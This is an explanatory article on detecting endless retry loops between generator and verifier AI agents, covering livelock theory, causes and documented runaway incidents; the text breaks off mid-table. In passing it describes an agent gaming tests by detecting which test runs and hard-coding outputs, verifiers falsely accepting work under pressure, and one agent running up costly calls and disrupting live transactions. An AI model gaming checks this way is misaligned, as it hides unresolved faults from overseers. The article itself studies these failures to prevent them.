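# Detecting endless retry loops between generator and verifier AI agents

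## What is a generator–verifier loop, and when is it stuck?

In a generator–verifier loop, one AI agent, the generator, produces a piece of work, and a second agent or an ordinary program, the verifier, accepts it or rejects it with reasons. After a rejection, the generator revises the work and resubmits it. Developers build these loops to write software, prove theorems and draft documents without a person reading every attempt. If the verifier keeps rejecting the work and nothing forces the loop to stop, it can run indefinitely, with each step looking like ordinary work and no human learning that the case is unresolved.

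An AI agent is a language model inside a control program. The model receives a goal, calls tools such as a file editor or a test runner, and reads the results. In the common design that *VReAct* (2026) describes, it continues until it decides that it has finished. That decision is weak evidence that the work is done. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, points to research in which models that corrected their own reasoning without outside feedback did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. A generator–verifier loop therefore adds a second party to check the work. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which compares practitioners' published accounts, reports that they stress the separation of "maker" and "checker" more than any other building block.

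### How the two sides exchange work

A round is one attempt followed by one verdict. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a notation for this exchange. In round $t$, the generator submits a proposal $X_t$, and the verifier returns a score $S_t$ and feedback $V_t$. The next proposal may depend in any way on everything that came before. Another quantity, $Y_t$, which is hidden during the run, equals 1 if the work is correct and 0 if it is not. The verifier is a substitute for a more resource-intensive check of $Y_t$, so it can approve work for which $Y_t = 0$. This error is called a false acceptance, and the paper's mathematics controls it. For simplicity, the paper fixes the number of rounds in advance, so it does not address endless loops.

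*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Rethlas, a theorem-proving system that uses a generator–verifier loop. The generator writes a "blueprint", a file of lemmas with proofs that ends in the main theorem. The verifier checks the file and returns a summary, a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repair. The cycle repeats until both lists are empty. The generator keeps its memory between rounds, while the verifier starts afresh each time and sees only the blueprint and the references, so that the generator's reasoning cannot influence it. This also means the verifier has no record of the changes it requested in the previous round.

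The exchange can also take the form of critique, in which an agent reads the work and objects in prose. In Self-Refine, a single model writes, criticises and revises its own text. Verification in the narrow sense replaces the opinion with a check that a program can run. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) uses both critique and verification. A program called Comparator checks proofs written in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics, and a reviewer agent looks for errors that Comparator cannot detect, such as a misreading of the problem.

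In a debate, each agent makes proposals and criticizes those of the others. The basic process is the same as in a test run, because agents revise an attempt in response to objections. In an example from Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, specialist agents for a city parks department debate a draft plan while a chat manager decides who speaks next. Microsoft advises against this format when the manager has no objective way to tell that the task is complete. It also suggests using three agents or fewer, partly because infinite loops become harder to prevent as the group grows.

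### The loop as a state machine

A state machine is a list of the conditions a system can be in and the moves it can make between them. The generator–verifier loop needs three working states and four endings.

| State | What happens | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | The generator produces or revises the work | Check, Cut off |
| Check | The verifier gives its verdict | Accepted, Retry, Cut off |
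| Retry | The control program decides whether to allow another round | Generate, Failed, Escalated, Cut off |
| Accepted | The verifier has approved the work | none |
| Failed | The program records that no attempt passed, and stops | none |
| Escalated | Retrying stops, and a named human who can decide receives the case with its record | none |
| Cut off | Something outside the loop ends it before any decision | none |

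Most possible failures depend on the Retry row. If Retry can lead only back to Generate, acceptance is the loop's only planned ending. Under the stopping rule of *ReasFlow* (2026), a research assistant for applied mathematics, a rejected proof goes back with an issue report and is revised until it meets the required standard. Taken literally, that rule would keep the agents working forever on a false theorem. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and found unbounded retries in published code too.

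Other designs include a way to exit Retry. *ChipArc* (2026), a system that writes and repairs the code from which engineers build chips, stops when a proposal passes or the system reaches a limit. The limits are 18 repair rounds and $11 per task on one benchmark, and 16 rounds and $4.50 on another, with a further limit on stagnation. When its attempts run out, it marks the task as failed and never presents an unaccepted proposal as the result. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) sets a default cap of five attempts and instructs the agent to report "incomplete" afterwards. Neither rule by itself refers the case to a person.

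Escalation needs its own component, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the escalator. When the loop stops without success, the escalator saves the state and hands the case, with a summary of the attempts, to a human or a "higher-level orchestrator". Handing it to an orchestrator is the weaker option, because an orchestrator is another program that may have its own retry rule, and the case still hasn't reached a person.

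A loop that lacks all of these exits may still be cut off, which stops the spending without anyone having decided anything about the work. According to *VReAct*, a typical agent that cannot make progress does not report failure. It keeps acting until it reaches a budget set from outside or, if there is none, until the servers refuse further requests.

Macedo read a public catalogue of fifty loops and found that 74% name their terminal states. His own list of terminal states is success, no-op, blocked, stalled and exhausted. These are reasons for stopping, and "stalled" does not specify whether anyone is told. The 74% figure comes from one catalogue that he coded himself, so it is at best a hint about practice elsewhere.

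### Deadlock, livelock and starvation

Computer scientists met these problems decades before language models, in programs whose parts run at the same time and depend on one another.

In a deadlock, the parties stop acting because each waits for another. The textbook case is the dining philosophers: five people sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork first, everyone waits forever for a second. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language-model agents on this problem. When all five acted at once without exchanging messages, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, over 20 to 30 episodes per model. An agent that chose its moves at random deadlocked 13% of the time. These rates include episodes that ran out of time before everyone had eaten, so they cover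 somewhat more than strict deadlocks.

In a livelock, the parties keep acting and changing state, but the task makes no progress. Ho, Smith and Hand (2005), in *On Deadlock, Livelock, and Forward Progress*, give the example of a browser that loads page A, which redirects to page B, which redirects back to page A. Every page load succeeds, but the user never gets to read anything. They also complain that the literature has used the word loosely, sometimes for any failure to finish, so it is best to keep to the narrow meaning. A livelock need not repeat itself exactly. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that robots that keep dodging one another can go through one avoidance manoeuvre after another without ever returning to an earlier position.

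In starvation, one party makes no progress while others do. For example, if an operating system spends all its time handling hardware interrupts, the user's programs never run, even though the machine is doing useful work.

An endless exchange between a generator and a verifier is a livelock. Unlike a deadlocked pair, which stops producing output, a livelocked pair keeps producing drafts, verdicts and log entries, so an alarm triggered by inactivity won't detect it.

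### Safety, liveness and the property that matters here

Requirements on a running program divide into two types, which Lamport named safety and liveness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the system never releases work the verifier rejected. Lamport's later teaching text, *Liveness*, gives a practical test: if a run breaks a safety property, a finite portion of the run is enough to show it.

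A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. Let $S^{*}$ be the set of all finite beginnings of a run, $S^{\omega}$ the set of all infinite sequences of states, and $P$ the set of runs that have the property. Then $P$ is a liveness property if and only if

$$\forall \alpha \in S^{*}\ \ \exists \beta \in S^{\omega}:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

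A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the verifier accepting an output. Any finite run could still continue to that point, so a log of five hundred rejections cannot by itself show that the property has failed.

Many liveness properties have the form that Alpern and Schneider call "leads-to": any event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another. Owicki and Lamport (1982), in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, offer a familiar instance, that each request for service will eventually be answered. The corresponding requirement for a generator–verifier loop is that every case is eventually accepted or escalated. In their notation, where $\Box$ means "now and forever" and $\Diamond$ means "now or sometime in the future", it reads as follows for each case $c$:

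$$\Box\big(\text{submitted}(c) \rightarrow \Diamond(\text{accepted}(c) \lor \text{escalated}(c))\big).$$

Termination alone does not meet this requirement. A loop that always ends in Failed terminates every time, but its unresolved cases stay in a log and no one with authority over them knows. A loop that always gets cut off has the same problem.

In another respect the requirement is too weak. A verifier that approves everything meets it, and so does a program that escalates every case on arrival. It must be paired with a safety property, that the verifier never accepts wrong work. (Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a run is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so needing both is normal.) The requirement also has no deadline, so an escalation would satisfy it however late it came. Adding "within ten rounds" turns it into a safety property, so a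 violation would be visible in a log. Ho and colleagues likewise treat a program as livelocked if it makes no progress within a set time.

### Two tests that cannot both pass

Suppose a coding agent has to repair the part of a billing program that rounds charges to whole cents. The verifier is a suite of forty automated tests, which the agent may not edit. One test requires the program to round a charge of 12.5 cents up to 13, but another, perhaps written years earlier by a different team, requires it to round the same charge down to 12. The other thirty-eight tests check other things and pass.

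| Round | Generator's change | "Round up" test | "Round down" test | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Round half-cents up | passes | fails | 39 of 40 |
| 2 | Round half-cents down | fails | passes | 39 of 40 |
| 3 | Round half-cents up | passes | fails | 39 of 40 |
| 4 | Round half-cents down | fails | passes | 39 of 40 |

The same calculation cannot return both 12 and 13, so no correct repair exists. In each round, the verifier accurately reports the failing test, and the generator fixes exactly that fault with a small, sensible change. The error is in the test suite, and to correct it, a person must decide which rounding rule the company wants.

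The agents have one way to reach Accepted without that person, which is for the generator to write code that recognises which test is running and returns whatever that test expects. Macedo lists related tricks, such as hard-coding the expected output, among the known ways agents pass a check without meeting its intent. Such a false acceptance would arguably be worse than the loop, because the contradiction would still be unresolved but would now be hidden.

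### Long loops and stuck loops

A loop is productive if its rounds bring the work closer to acceptance, and stuck if no further round under the same rules can get the work accepted. The billing agent is stuck from round 1, even though its record then shows only one rejection, which wouldn't normally cause concern.

A loop can be productive even when the verifier rejects most candidates. *QED* (2026) presents a system for proving open mathematical problems. Its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, or about 8%.

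*Veritas* (2026) reports the verdict on each of 32 rounds of proposed improvements to a system that writes verifiers. Researchers designed many of the edits themselves, so this was only partly a loop between machines. The developers accepted changes in rounds 3, 4, 15 and 25, the last two for a single benchmark each. By round 11 there had been seven rejections in a row, and an acceptance followed in round 15. By round 32 there had again been seven in a row, and the loop ended there without another acceptance. A rule that stopped the loop after seven consecutive rejections would have ended it at round 11, before the last two accepted changes.

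So we need something other than the count to tell the two cases apart. One candidate is whether feedback changes what the agent does next, which Macedo treats as the condition for having a loop. The billing agent meets that condition because each verdict changes its next action, but each change undoes the one before.

A better candidate is a progress measure, a quantity chosen in advance whose change shows that the task is closer to completion. For the billing agent, the number of passing tests is a suitable measure, and it stays at 39. A flat measure suggests that the loop is stuck but doesn't prove it, because useful work sometimes requires steps that don't immediately improve the measure. *ChipArc* allows for this by letting its agent continue for a few rounds from a rejected version that has not improved its rank, in a temporary branch with its own limits.

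Choosing the measure requires knowledge of the task; Ho and colleagues call progress "an inherently domain-specific concept". A careless choice can hide the problem completely. If the billing team tracks the number of failing tests that the agent has repaired, that number goes up by one every round from round 2 onward, for as long as the loop runs.

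## Why do agents keep retrying instead of stopping?

The billing agent kept retrying because two of its tests contradicted each other. Loops have other causes too, and each leaves a different record. In some loops the same attempt comes back every few rounds, while in others every attempt and objection is new. The cause also determines who can end the loop. Any programmer can repair a faulty parser, but only someone with authority over the requirements can resolve a contradiction between them.

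### Faults in the requirements and the checks

When no output can meet the requirements, every rejection is correct and more work cannot help. The billing agent alternated between two versions, which revealed the problem, but often no such pattern appears. Suppose someone asks a theorem-proving pair to prove that $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every whole number $n$. The claim holds from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where the value is $41^2$. The generator first checks ten cases and generalises, and the verifier replies that examples are not a proof. Next, the generator tries induction, and the verifier finds that the induction step assumes the conclusion. The generator then shows, correctly, that no prime below 41 divides the expression, and the verifier points out that a larger prime might. The attempts get better, but none can succeed. One solution is to accept a counterexample as a result too.

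A verifier can also keep rejecting work that is good enough. Say the generator drafts a notice about a service outage. In round 1, the verifier objects that the notice doesn't say when service will resume. The generator adds the time, and in round 2 the verifier flags the opening sentence as too long. The generator splits the sentence, and in round 3 the verifier flags the tone as abrupt. Each objection is defensible and the generator resolves each one, but the loop continues because the verifier's instructions tell it to look for problems without defining when the work is acceptable. A verifier that starts afresh each round, as the one in Rethlas does, may be more prone to this because it has no record that it let the same sentence pass a round earlier.

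Even a fixed checklist can produce new objections by chance. If a model judges 20 items and has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each one, independently, flawless work passes with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. With 100 items, the probability falls to about 0.6%, or one acceptance in roughly 170 rounds. Such a loop would eventually end, but few budgets would last that long.

The fix for one check can undo the fix for another, even when some answer would pass both. In the next example, a generator writes the message that customers see when a payment fails. A privacy check runs first, and a clarity check runs only if the message passes.

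| Round | Message | Privacy check | Clarity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment failed. Card 1234 5678 9012 3456 has expired. | fails: shows the card number | does not run |
| 2 | Payment failed. | passes | fails: gives no reason |
| 3 | Payment failed. Card 1234 5678 9012 3456 has expired. | fails: shows the card number | does not run |

"Payment failed because your card has expired" would pass both checks. The generator doesn't produce this message because it receives one objection at a time and fixes only that one. Running both checks in every round and returning all the objections together would probably end this loop, but it wouldn't help the billing agent, whose tests actually conflict.

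Some loops continue after the work is acceptable because the control program doesn't recognize the verifier's approval. The program may accept only an exact word, such as APPROVED. Suppose the verifier writes in round 1 that the file looks good and needs no changes. The program doesn't find APPROVED, so it requests another revision. In round 2, the generator has nothing to fix, so it renames a few variables, and the verifier again approves in a full sentence. The generator can cause the same problem by putting a friendly sentence before a correct answer, particularly if the parser returns only "invalid format" without identifying the offending text.

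Bad formatting was common with at least one small model from 2024. *MASLab* (2025) analysed the failures of AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, running on Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. Format errors made up 53% of its failures on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 57% on MATH, a set of competition problems. In these cases the system gave no final answer, so a retry rule would have had something to act on, but the figures don't show that any retry would have gone on forever.

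### Lost memory and handovers

A model's only record of earlier attempts is what the control program puts into its input. When that record grows too long, the program may drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary. Suppose a coding agent is repairing a network request that keeps failing, and its input has room for only the last three attempts. It tries a longer timeout in round 1, a different library in round 2, a proxy in round 3 and a smaller request in round 4. By round 5, the input no longer shows that the longer timeout failed, so the agent may try it again. It can repeat these four attempts indefinitely without its input ever containing the same attempt twice.

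Two agents can also pass a task back and forth without either attempting it. A coding agent finds that a program won't start because a password is missing, decides that passwords belong to the operations agent, and hands the task over. The operations agent sees that the configuration file refers to the wrong password, decides that this is a fault in the code, and hands the task back. Both decisions fit the agents' instructions. Neither agent has rejected anything, so a limit on rejected attempts doesn't stop the loop.

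The MAST taxonomy (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types. In its latest version, "step repetition" is the most common, at 15.7% of failures, and "unaware of termination conditions" accounts for another 12.4%. The recorded runs used models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, released between 2023 and early 2025, so the rates come from systems well behind those of late 2026.

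*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models. Its overall percentages match MAST's to the decimal, so they are very unlikely to be a separate measurement, but it also reports counts for each model. Step repetition was the most common failure for every model, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini-3-Flash. However, Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Repeating a step seems to be an ordinary part of exploring a problem, so repetition alone is weak evidence that a run is stuck.

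*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues derived MAST from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, and that their definition of step repetition assumes such a shared process. Their rates therefore don't carry over to agents that each keep a private record, such as agents belonging to two different companies.

### When the model decides when to stop

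Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, isolated the model's decision that its work is finished. He gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it and went on to the next or declared that it had converged. Stroganov normally capped runs at 20 versions. He ran each model three times under each of three instructions (to do whatever it liked, to make itself happier, or to make itself better), for a total of 54 runs.

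The same model wrote the prompt, tested it and decided whether to continue, with no separate verifier. The experiment therefore shows what happens when only the model's own judgment can end a loop, but it isn't direct evidence of how a generator responds to rejection.

Stroganov tested whether the changes made under the "better" instruction were real improvements. He regenerated answers under the old and new prompts and had the same model compare them blind, counting a preference only if the model chose the same answer after he swapped their order.

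| Model | Runs in which it declared convergence | Share of its own drafts it rejected | Blind comparisons: new prompt better / old prompt better / no reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | no test |
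| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 (11%) | 3.6% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions to see whether it would end on its own past the cap, but the model still did not stop. The step from version 49 to version 50 is typical. GPT-4o kept all eight sections of the prompt and changed adjectives in the headings, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic". Its note called this a "remarkable evolution". The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words throughout, though about 30% of its distinct words were new each time. A monitor that treated either new text or the model's notes as evidence of progress would have missed the loop for a hundred rounds.

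Other models also failed to stop. Late in one run, Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and described the result as "a genuine step forward". Gemini-3 Pro, asked to make itself happier, invented a series of personas, each of which began by criticising the previous one. In one run, the Weaver persona appeared at versions 10, 14 and 19, and the Gardener at versions 5, 11, 15 and 20. This resembles the critic that always finds a new objection, except that here a single model both generates and criticises, and its objections eventually lead it back to a persona it has already discarded.

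The models may have kept retrying partly because of how they tested their work. The possibility that a difference between two versions was due to chance appears in none of their 631 notes and declarations, and no model repeated a test to check. A model that treats one favourable conversation as proof of improvement can find an improvement in every round. The two Claude models also tested each version more and threw away most of their drafts. But rejecting drafts isn't enough to make a model stop, since Gemini-3 Pro rejected 44% of its drafts and still stopped in only two runs.

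Runs also converged less often when the instruction was to become better (7 of 18) than when there was no assigned goal (15 of 18). "Make it better" has no clear stopping point, so developers who use it in a loop can expect some models to keep making changes. The rates for individual models are a poor guide to today's systems, because each model had only nine runs and the models date from mid-2024 to late 2025. The difference between models is more useful, because a working loop may end only because of the model it uses, and replacing that model could make it run endlessly.

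### A text can settle and still fail

With a narrower task, revision does tend to die down. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten times each, with instructions to improve the writing and preserve every claim and number. They measured the size of each revision as

$$\Delta_t = \frac{d_t}{L_t},$$

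where $d_t$ is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn $V_t$, the text after $t$ revisions, into the next version, and $L_t$ is the length of the longer of the two. They counted a text as settled once two revisions in a row each had $\Delta_t$ below 0.02 and changed the word count by less than 3%.

All 50 abstracts settled, after an average of 2.4 revisions at the model's default randomness and 1.4 at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness. At the default setting, the average size of a revision closely followed the curve $\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.0070$. The first term nearly disappears within a few rounds, but the constant means that small edits, of under 1% of the text, never quite stop. GPT-5.5 returned the text unchanged at some point in 94% of the default runs, but only 56% ended that way. At least 38% of the texts must therefore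 have gone unchanged for a round and then changed again.

Wu and colleagues report no large or lasting swings between versions. Their measure compares only neighbouring versions, so it can't distinguish a hyphen that is added and removed in alternate rounds from a slow drift in wording, but the changes are tiny either way. Much of the contrast with GPT-4o's hundred rewrites probably comes from the task, since an editor who must preserve every claim soon runs out of things to change. The models also differ, and neither experiment separates the effect of the model from that of the task.

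However, the generator can settle on a text that the verifier keeps rejecting. In each round with feedback, the generator applies its revision function $R$ to the text $V_t$ and the verifier's objection $F_t$, which gives $V_{t+1} = R(V_t, F_t)$. Suppose a text $V^{*}$ always draws the same objection $F$, and the generator responds by returning the text unchanged, so that $R(V^{*}, F) = V^{*}$. If both agents are deterministic and see nothing else, every later round will be identical.

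A generator told to preserve every claim in an abstract may settle on 180 words when the journal's submission program rejects anything over 150. The generator cannot drop any claim, so it returns the same 180 words, and the program rejects them again. Wu and colleagues' loop could not get into this state because nothing in it could reject a text. They suggest stopping once the edits stay small, which would save money here too, but the abstract would still be too long and someone would have to decide which claim to cut.

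### Debates that do not end

A debate ends when the agents agree, which can take a long time if they change their answers too rarely or too readily. Suppose two agents hold different answers and, in each round, simultaneously and independently adopt the other's answer with probability $p$. They agree in the next round only if exactly one of them switches, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. If $p$ is 0.5, agreement takes two rounds on average. If $p$ is 0.01, it takes about 50 rounds because usually neither agent switches. If $p$ is 0.99, it also takes about 50 because usually both switch, which just swaps their answers.

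*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) describes two agents that never agree on a bill. One refuses at every turn to endorse it because the bill lacks enforcement mechanisms, while the other always endorses it because it puts coalition unity first and prefers an imperfect law to none. Each agent's off-the-record answers match its public ones. Both acknowledge the same history but weigh it differently, in line with the personas the experimenters gave them, so another round would add no new information.

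How often two models fail to agree depends heavily on which models are paired. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit, chosen because human commenters disagreed about them. Both models answered at the same time, then read each other's reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 never agreed in 9.4% of the disputes, Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 11.5%, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini in 17.4%. These figures include the many disputes on which the models agreed in the first round. Among the rest, the unresolved share was about 28% for Claude and GPT-4.1 and 37.5% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

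GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini, while Gemini changed its own in 41%. Most of those debates could therefore end only if Gemini changed its verdict, and two copies of GPT-4.1 that started with different verdicts would presumably have kept disagreeing. Persistent disagreement also occurs on questions with a correct answer. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that about 10% of initial disagreements between two Llama or two Qwen models on MMLU-Pro did not end in agreement.

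More recent models can be just as firm. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) ran committees of two or three members on 50 questions of political and social opinion, using three GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Members were told at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet they ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the committee. This count includes any members who agreed from the start, and the set-up did not require a common answer. Still, a control program that treated friendlier language as a sign of approaching agreement would mostly be measuring the effect of its own instructions about tone.

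There is less direct evidence of agents swapping positions. In a swap, agent A recommends a refund in round 1 and agent B opposes it. Each changes its answer in response to the other's argument, so in round 2 A opposes the refund and B recommends it, and in round 3 they swap back. This requires the agents to answer simultaneously, because an agent that answers second has already seen the other's new position. The closest measurement is in *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), where one round of standard debate raised the share of questions without a majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2% on one set of 500 questions. A modified form of debate in the same experiments left the share at 0.4%, so the protocol caused the increase, not the questions. The result shows that debate can break up agreement, which swapping requires, but it doesn't show whether any two agents swapped answers.

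Agreement between agents may not last. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes three agents that answer 17, 17 and 13 to a mathematical problem. A rule that stops at a majority would accept 17, but agents often revise their answers after reading the others' reasoning, so the majority might be gone a round later. Agents averaged 2.0 to 2.3 rounds to converge on easier problem sets and 4.1 on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A round limit that suits easy problems may therefore cut off work on hard ones while the answers are still changing.

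A discussion can also drift away from its question. Three agents summarise an article adequately in the first turn. One then proposes a smoother phrase, another adds some context, a third sharpens the new context, and by the seventh turn the summary contains points that a reader of the article would not recognise. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, measured this over ten tasks. Three agents with different expert personas, all running on Llama-3.1-70B, debated for seven turns, and after each turn $r$ the researchers compared the current answer $\hat{y}^{(r)}$ with the reference answer $y$:

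$$\text{FOCUS}_r = M(\hat{y}^{(r)}, y) - M(\hat{y}^{(r-1)}, y).$$

Here $M$ is a quality score between 0 and 1, so a negative value means that the turn made the answer worse.

| Type of task | Debates that drifted at some point | Drifting debates that later recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, paraphrase, translation | 74.6% to 88.6% | 8.5% to 19.8% |
| Following precise instructions | 20.8% | 44.7% |
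| Reasoning and knowledge questions | 6.6% to 15.5% | 18.5% to 45.4% |

The high rates for writing tasks include very small losses, because any change of wording can lower the score slightly. Drift was rarer but more serious on multiple-choice questions, where it meant abandoning a correct answer for a wrong one. Eight people examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates. They most often marked a lack of progress (60 debates), which covers repetition, circular discussion and unproductive disagreement. They saw none of the listed problems in 29 excerpts, so the score doesn't always match human judgment.

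Becker and colleagues also found that in 99% of debates the agents first agreed within two turns. The debates still ran to the seventh turn because the experiment was designed to study long discussions. Much of the measured drift may therefore come from agents that had already agreed and could only tinker with their answer. Agents in a loop without an exit are in the same position. Besides wasting rounds, they may change an answer that was acceptable early on into one that is no longer acceptable when the loop finally stops.

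### Agreement that comes too early

The opposite failure is at least as well documented. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, putting three copies of the same model in each debate. As a control, the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the debating groups that had started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups that only reconsidered.

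Little of that unanimity reflected better answers. For two of the models, three-round debates were about one percentage point more accurate than a simple vote on the initial answers. The third model's gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than in the control. When the three copies initially split two to one and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, whether or not it was right.

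Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong. Three agents with unrelated errors count as three voters, and three that always err together count as one. After twelve rounds of debate, the three copies counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, against 1.70 to 2.10 in the control.

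These results seem to conflict with Qian's, in which agents rarely changed their positions. The experiments used models of different sizes and different kinds of questions. Many of the questions had correct answers in one experiment, while none did in the other. Using copies of one model doesn't explain the different results, because committees of copies rarely changed their positions in Qian's experiment either. We can't safely assume that debate generally tends towards either deadlock or easy consensus. The pressure can also build over time. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents that had kept a correct answer in the first round were less able to resist disagreement after the second.

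In a generator–verifier loop, premature agreement means false acceptance, where the verifier approves work it should reject. If the verifier does this after enough resubmissions, the loop ends and the log shows a short, successful run. Developers who stop endless rejection by telling the verifier to be more accommodating may be replacing it with false acceptance.

Batra and colleagues' experiments also suggest how a verifier gives way to a generator. When an agent changed its answer during debate, the new answer could already be recovered in 49% to 65% of cases right after the agent read the others' messages, before it wrote any reasoning. In the control, this was possible in 13% to 35% of cases. With Qwen3.5-9B, reading the others' reasoning also moved an agent about twice as far as reading only their answers. This supports Rethlas's practice of hiding the generator's reasoning from the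 verifier.

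## What happened in the documented incidents?

Published accounts of runaway agents mix three kinds of failure: a single agent that repeats a step, two agents that keep answering each other, and an agent that keeps creating more agents. All three can run up large bills, and headline writers tend to call them all loops. Only the second kind can involve a generator–verifier pair, and apart from one laboratory experiment, the published cases of that kind are few and poorly documented.

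### A single agent that repeats a step

A global financial-services company assigned an AI agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, with permission to read and change its billing databases. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The agent reached a record with a corrupted null value (a null marks an empty field) and called a formatting tool to handle it. When the tool failed, the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. The bill came to about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live business transactions. Churchill doesn't say who noticed or what ended the run.

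*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the same sum in its headline, but Churchill appears to have drawn on that article, so the two aren't independent sources for the figure.

The figures work out to more than four calls per second, at about $3.30 each. An agent that waits for each answer could hardly keep up that pace, so this one was probably making many calls at once. It was spending roughly $830 a minute, so someone who checked every half hour could have found $25,000 gone at the first check. Only one agent was involved, and the closest thing to a verifier's verdict was the error from the tool.

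In *Agentic AI Is a Mess*, Ben tells a similar story on a smaller scale. An agent extracting an address from a PDF confused the field names "billing_address" and "address_billing" and looped until the bill reached $2,400. Ben writes both that he got the bill himself and that he audited the system where it happened, and he uses the story to introduce the design he recommends, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the type of mistake.

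The software company Relux Works got better figures from its own logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which it examined in September 2026. *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* is about "goal mode", in which the control program restarts the model 0.03 seconds after every turn. When the agent has to wait for something, the program requires proof that it is waiting, so the agent keeps checking whether the thing is ready. Only one of the available models had a tool for pausing. At each check, the model reread a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text).

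Of the 3,808 sessions in the company's archive, the 52 that used goal mode consumed half of all input tokens. On average, they used about 72 times as many per session as the rest, though developers probably choose goal mode for longer jobs, so not all of it was waste. The agent in such a session is waiting, but the control program keeps it constantly active.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, chat access and their own servers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Early on, the team told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It repeatedly replied to messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when to stop. The researchers first told the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, then restricted it to unread emails. This refinement took several days. They report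 no cost for the incident.

### Two agents that answer each other

Shapira and colleagues also tried to create an endless conversation on purpose. On 8 February 2026, a researcher who owned neither Ash nor Flux told the two agents to act as relays. Each was to reply to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question, so every message called for another. The exchange lasted about an hour, a figure also given on the project page of Bau Lab (2026), the group behind the experiment. During that time, the agents drifted into designing a protocol for coordinating agents. The researchers were watching, but the agents ended the exchange themselves by cancelling the scheduled jobs that kept the relay going.

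A copy of the paper's text on OwnYourAI gives the relay's duration as "at least nine days", and a set of third-party slides, also titled *Agents of Chaos*, repeats that figure and adds a total of more than 60,000 tokens. Both probably go back to an earlier version of the paper. One hour is better supported, since the paper's current text and the project page both give it. Nine days would also mean a very slow conversation, at under 300 tokens an hour. The relay was cheap in either case, since 60,000 tokens would cost 90 cents even at $15 per million.

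The relay was the last of four attempts to make the agents loop:

| Attempt | What the researcher asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
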